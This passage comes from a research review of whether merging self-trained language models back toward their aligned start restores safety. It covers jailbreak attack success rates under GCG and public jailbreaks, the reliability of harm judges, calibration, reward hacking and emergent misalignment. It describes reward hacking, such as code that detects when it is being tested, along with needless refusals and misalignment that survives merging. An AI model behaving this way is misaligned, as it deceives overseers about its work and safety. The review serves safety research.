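On Qwen and Llama, the mathematics models appear safer than the aligned models they started from. Ma and colleagues concluded that this was largely a scoring artefact, mostly from requests for copyrighted text. HarmBench officially counts such a reply as harmful only if it closely reproduces the original, but the two judges flagged 21% of the copyright replies that Ma and colleagues rechecked, while the official check flagged none. The mathematics training probably reduced false alarms more than harm.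 It left little or no damage to repair on these two models, so these results can't show whether merging back would have helped.

### The same models under attack

An adaptive test lets an attacker adjust to the model within a fixed budget. Ma and colleagues used GCG, a standard automated attack, on 50 of the requests. The table gives the mathematics merges' ASR in percent on those 50, first with fixed prompts and then under GCG.

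| Version | Qwen | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned start | 24 → 48 | 20 → 22 | 50 → 50 |
| λ = 0.2 | 24 → 38 | 8 → 6 | 54 → 58 |
| λ = 0.6 | 10 → 28 | 6 → 12 | 64 → 54 |
| λ = 1 | 12 → 36 | 4 → 10 | 58 → 56 |

The Qwen and Llama merges at λ = 0.6 look almost equally safe on fixed prompts, but the attack succeeded more than twice as often on Qwen. With five times the attack budget, the success rates were 40% for Qwen and 12% for Llama. A second attack, which used six public jailbreaks, succeeded 66–76% of the time on Qwen's mathematics merges and 22–24% of the time on Llama's.

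Much of this weakness was already present in the aligned models. Under GCG, the unmerged Qwen had a higher attack success rate than any of its mathematics merges. The second attack produced similar results on three more models, again with fixed prompts for comparison and mathematics merges at λ = 0.6.

| Aligned start | Fixed prompts, unmerged → merged, % | Second attack, unmerged → merged, % |
|---|---|---|
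| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 → 10 | 76 → 70 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8 → 14 | 54 → 70 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 → 2 | 64 → 60 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 → 14 | 16 → 14 |

Both before and after merging, Gemma had the best score on fixed prompts and one of the worst under attack. Only the larger Qwen did noticeably worse after merging, by eight requests out of 50, which could be chance. Under the GCG attack, the same merged model did better than the unmerged one (10% against 20%).

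The study's main result is therefore more about aligned models than about merging. It still matters for a self-training loop, because a developer should attack the starting model before relying on it as an anchor. The test should include more than one attack, because GCG never succeeded on the unmerged Gemma but the second attack succeeded 64% of the time.

Ma and colleagues also propose a repair, SubSafe-Merge, which removes the part of a task vector that lies along the directions in which the uncensored model differs from the aligned one. On Qwen merged with the uncensored model, it cut the ASR on fixed prompts from 46% to 18% without reducing mathematics accuracy. It did not help after harmless fine-tuning on Alpaca, where the ASR was 28% without it and 29% with it. It also failed on a model uncensored by further training. Self-training on correct solutions is more like the Alpaca case,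 so SubSafe-Merge is unlikely to help there.

### What the judges get wrong

Merging studies differ a good deal in how they decide that a reply is harmful.

| Measure | Example | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal keywords | Peng and colleagues | Counts nonsense as compliance |
| One safety classifier | Farn and colleagues | Passes on that classifier's biases |
| Two classifiers that must agree | Ma and colleagues | Misses harm that either one overlooks |
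| A general language model | Qi and colleagues | Can vary with the judge and the subject |

Ma and colleagues checked their judges against 100 replies that they had labelled by hand. They report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two-judge rule agreed with the human labels 84% of the time. Chance alone would give about 53%, so κ was 0.66. Used alone, HarmBench's classifier had a κ of 0.78, and Llama Guard 3 had a κ of 0.42 because it flagged too many replies. Requiring two judges to agree made the scores less accurate than using HarmBench's classifier alone. The contrast between Qwen and Llama was about as large with that classifier alone.

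*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared standard judges' verdicts with human labels on 6,442 samples and found that the judges substantially overestimate how often attacks succeed. It also warns that when replies differ from those a judge was built for, a measurement error can look like a real change in safety.

How much this matters for merging depends on whether the errors are the same for every model. Let t be the share of harmful replies that the judge flags and f the share of harmless replies that it flags by mistake. Then

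measured ASR = f + (t − f) × true ASR

Suppose that t is 90% and f is 10%, and that the true ASR is 2% for the aligned start, 22% after training and 7% after merging. The measured rates are 11.6%, 27.6% and 15.6%. All three are too high, but they still correctly show that merging removes 75% of the added harm. Now suppose that merging also changes the style of the replies, so that f drops to 5% for the merged model. Its measured rate falls to about 11%, and merging appears to remove 104% of the added harm. Some of Djuhera and colleagues' merges scored above 100%, possibly because of an effect like this.

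*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that LLM judges are better at recognising explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields, such as finance. A test scored by these judges could therefore miss a merged model that gives subtly dangerous advice, even if it catches one that explains how to hurt people.

Even a perfect judge of harm would not detect needless refusals. SkillSafe-Bench has no test for them, although Zhao and colleagues' results for RESTA had shown that a repaired model can refuse many harmless requests. A model can also score well on safety because it has lost the ability to give a harmful answer, like Tan and colleagues' model that wrote safe but meaningless strings. Ma and colleagues guard against this by reporting capability alongside every safety score. That is a sensible minimum, though a mathematics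 score can't show whether a model still writes coherent replies to other requests.

### Honesty and calibration

A model can refuse every harmful request and still mislead people by sounding sure of wrong answers. Hu and colleagues found that post-training raised the average confidence of Gemma models on difficult science questions from about 40% to over 90%, with no comparable gain in accuracy. Calibration is only one part of honesty, but researchers have measured it in models interpolated between a starting model and a genuinely self-trained one.

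In *EpiCaR*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) trained six small models for three rounds on each model's own correct solutions to mathematics problems, then merged each final checkpoint once with its starting weights. To measure confidence, they asked each model whether its answer was right and recorded the probability it gave to "yes". Qwen-3-4B lost the most calibration.

| λ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
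|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, % | 40.7 | 41.8 | 41.6 | 42.3 | 42.6 | 43.2 |
| Calibration error | 0.093 | 0.102 | 0.143 | 0.191 | 0.240 | 0.273 |

At λ = 0.6, the merged model kept 65% of the gain in accuracy and 54% of the added calibration error, whereas the favourable parabolas predict 84% and 36%. The 65% figure is rough because the whole gain was only 2.5 points, but calibration error clearly rises steadily, and merging does not give the favourable trade-off that the parabolas predict. Yeom and colleagues did better when they also trained the model to judge its own answers, including the wrong ones. That model reached 43.5% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.137.

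They describe overconfidence as a regular side effect of this kind of self-training, but that description fits Qwen-3-4B much better than the other five models. Calibration error fell slightly in three of those five and rose by no more than 0.023 in the other two, so merging had little increase to reverse.

The evidence on fabricated claims is less direct and less encouraging. Yang and colleagues found that merging successive checkpoints did not restore Mistral's honesty, but they trained those checkpoints on supplied preference data, so the result may not carry over to self-training.

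### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. For example, a program might pass its tests by detecting when it is being tested. This is an obvious risk for a loop that trains on whatever scores well.

Most studies of how to repair reward hacking change the training. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), removing the hacked examples before supervised fine-tuning kept hacking near zero throughout the reinforcement learning that followed. Penalising detected hacking also worked, cutting the hacking rate on HumanEval, which was not part of the training, from 38% to 15%. *UMM-RM* (2025) uses merging against reward hacking, but it merges parts of the reward model, not the model being trained.

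Wolf and colleagues provide the closest evidence on merging the trained model. Their interpolation between rounds reduced over-optimisation but did not fix the worst runs. Whether merging with the aligned starting model removes a learned hack is an open question. If hacking inflates the task score, a developer who picks the λ with the best score will tend to pick one that preserves the hack.

### Emergent misalignment

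Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. For instance, a model trained to give bad medical advice may start giving harmful answers to questions about boredom or marriage. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B models and Phi-4 on several datasets of narrow bad behaviour, including insecure code and risky financial advice. In most cases, broad misalignment grew as the loss on the training data fell. None of the learning-rate schedules they tried gave much better behaviour at the same or lower loss.

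Even training on the highest-voted answers to chemistry questions on a public forum caused some broad misalignment, though less than training on the most down-voted ones. This makes the problem more relevant to self-training, where the data usually looks harmless.

Zhang and colleagues also show how easily a small test can mislead. They looked for the largest difference in harmlessness where one training run behaved better than another despite having a lower loss. It was 19 points out of 100 on 24 general questions, even though the model answered each question 50 times, but only 4 points on 200 questions. Sampling noise alone would shrink by a factor of about 2.9, and the difference shrank by a factor of more than four, so most of the 19-point difference was probably noise. A comparison of merged models on a couple of dozen questions could mislead in the same way.

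They did not interpolate any weights, but Zhou and Rodolà (2026) did in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*. Zhou and Rodolà used published LoRA adapters, trained on bad medical or risky financial advice, that made Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct misaligned. They averaged each adapter with a second one, which was either a harmless adapter of the same size or another that caused misalignment. The table shows the percentage of broad misalignment that remained, where λ is the first adapter's share of the average. When both adapters caused misalignment, 100% means the weighted average of their separate misalignment levels.

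| Model and partner | λ = 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, harmless partner | 78 | 62 | 37 | 10 | 1 |
| Qwen, misaligned partner | 89 | 91 | 83 | 96 | 95 |
| Llama, harmless partner | 77 | 45 | 19 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama, misaligned partner | 92 | 86 | 88 | 83 | 92 |

With a harmless partner, a half merge removed practically all the broad misalignment, whereas the parabola predicts that 25% would remain. The narrow behaviour lasted longer. For Qwen trained on bad medical advice, 10% of the broad misalignment remained at λ = 0.6, compared with 37% of the bad medical advice. Across four misaligned models and seven mixing weights, the narrow behaviour survived significantly better than the broad misalignment in 22 of 28 comparisons and significantly worse in none. Shrinking the misaligned add-on, which is the same as merging with the aligned starting model, gave results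 in the same direction.

A merged model can look safer than it is, because it may answer general questions acceptably while still giving dangerous advice in the field where it was trained. In a self-training loop that rewards working code, checking for this means inspecting the model's code for security flaws as well as asking it general questions about values.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) also reports that removing certain weights before fine-tuning limited how far misalignment spread, while the model learned the narrow behaviour just as well. However, choosing what to protect is difficult. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), blocking weight updates along directions linked to a misaligned persona left broad misalignment at 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the block. Repairs that remove a "harmful"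 direction from the weights may also have little effect.

No published study appears to have measured honesty in the wider sense, reward hacking or emergent misalignment in models interpolated between an aligned starting model and its self-trained checkpoint. Zhou and Rodolà trained their misaligned models on deliberately bad advice and merged only LoRA adapters. Still, their results from merging two misaligned models suggest that interpolating with a moving anchor would preserve most of any broad misalignment from an early training round.
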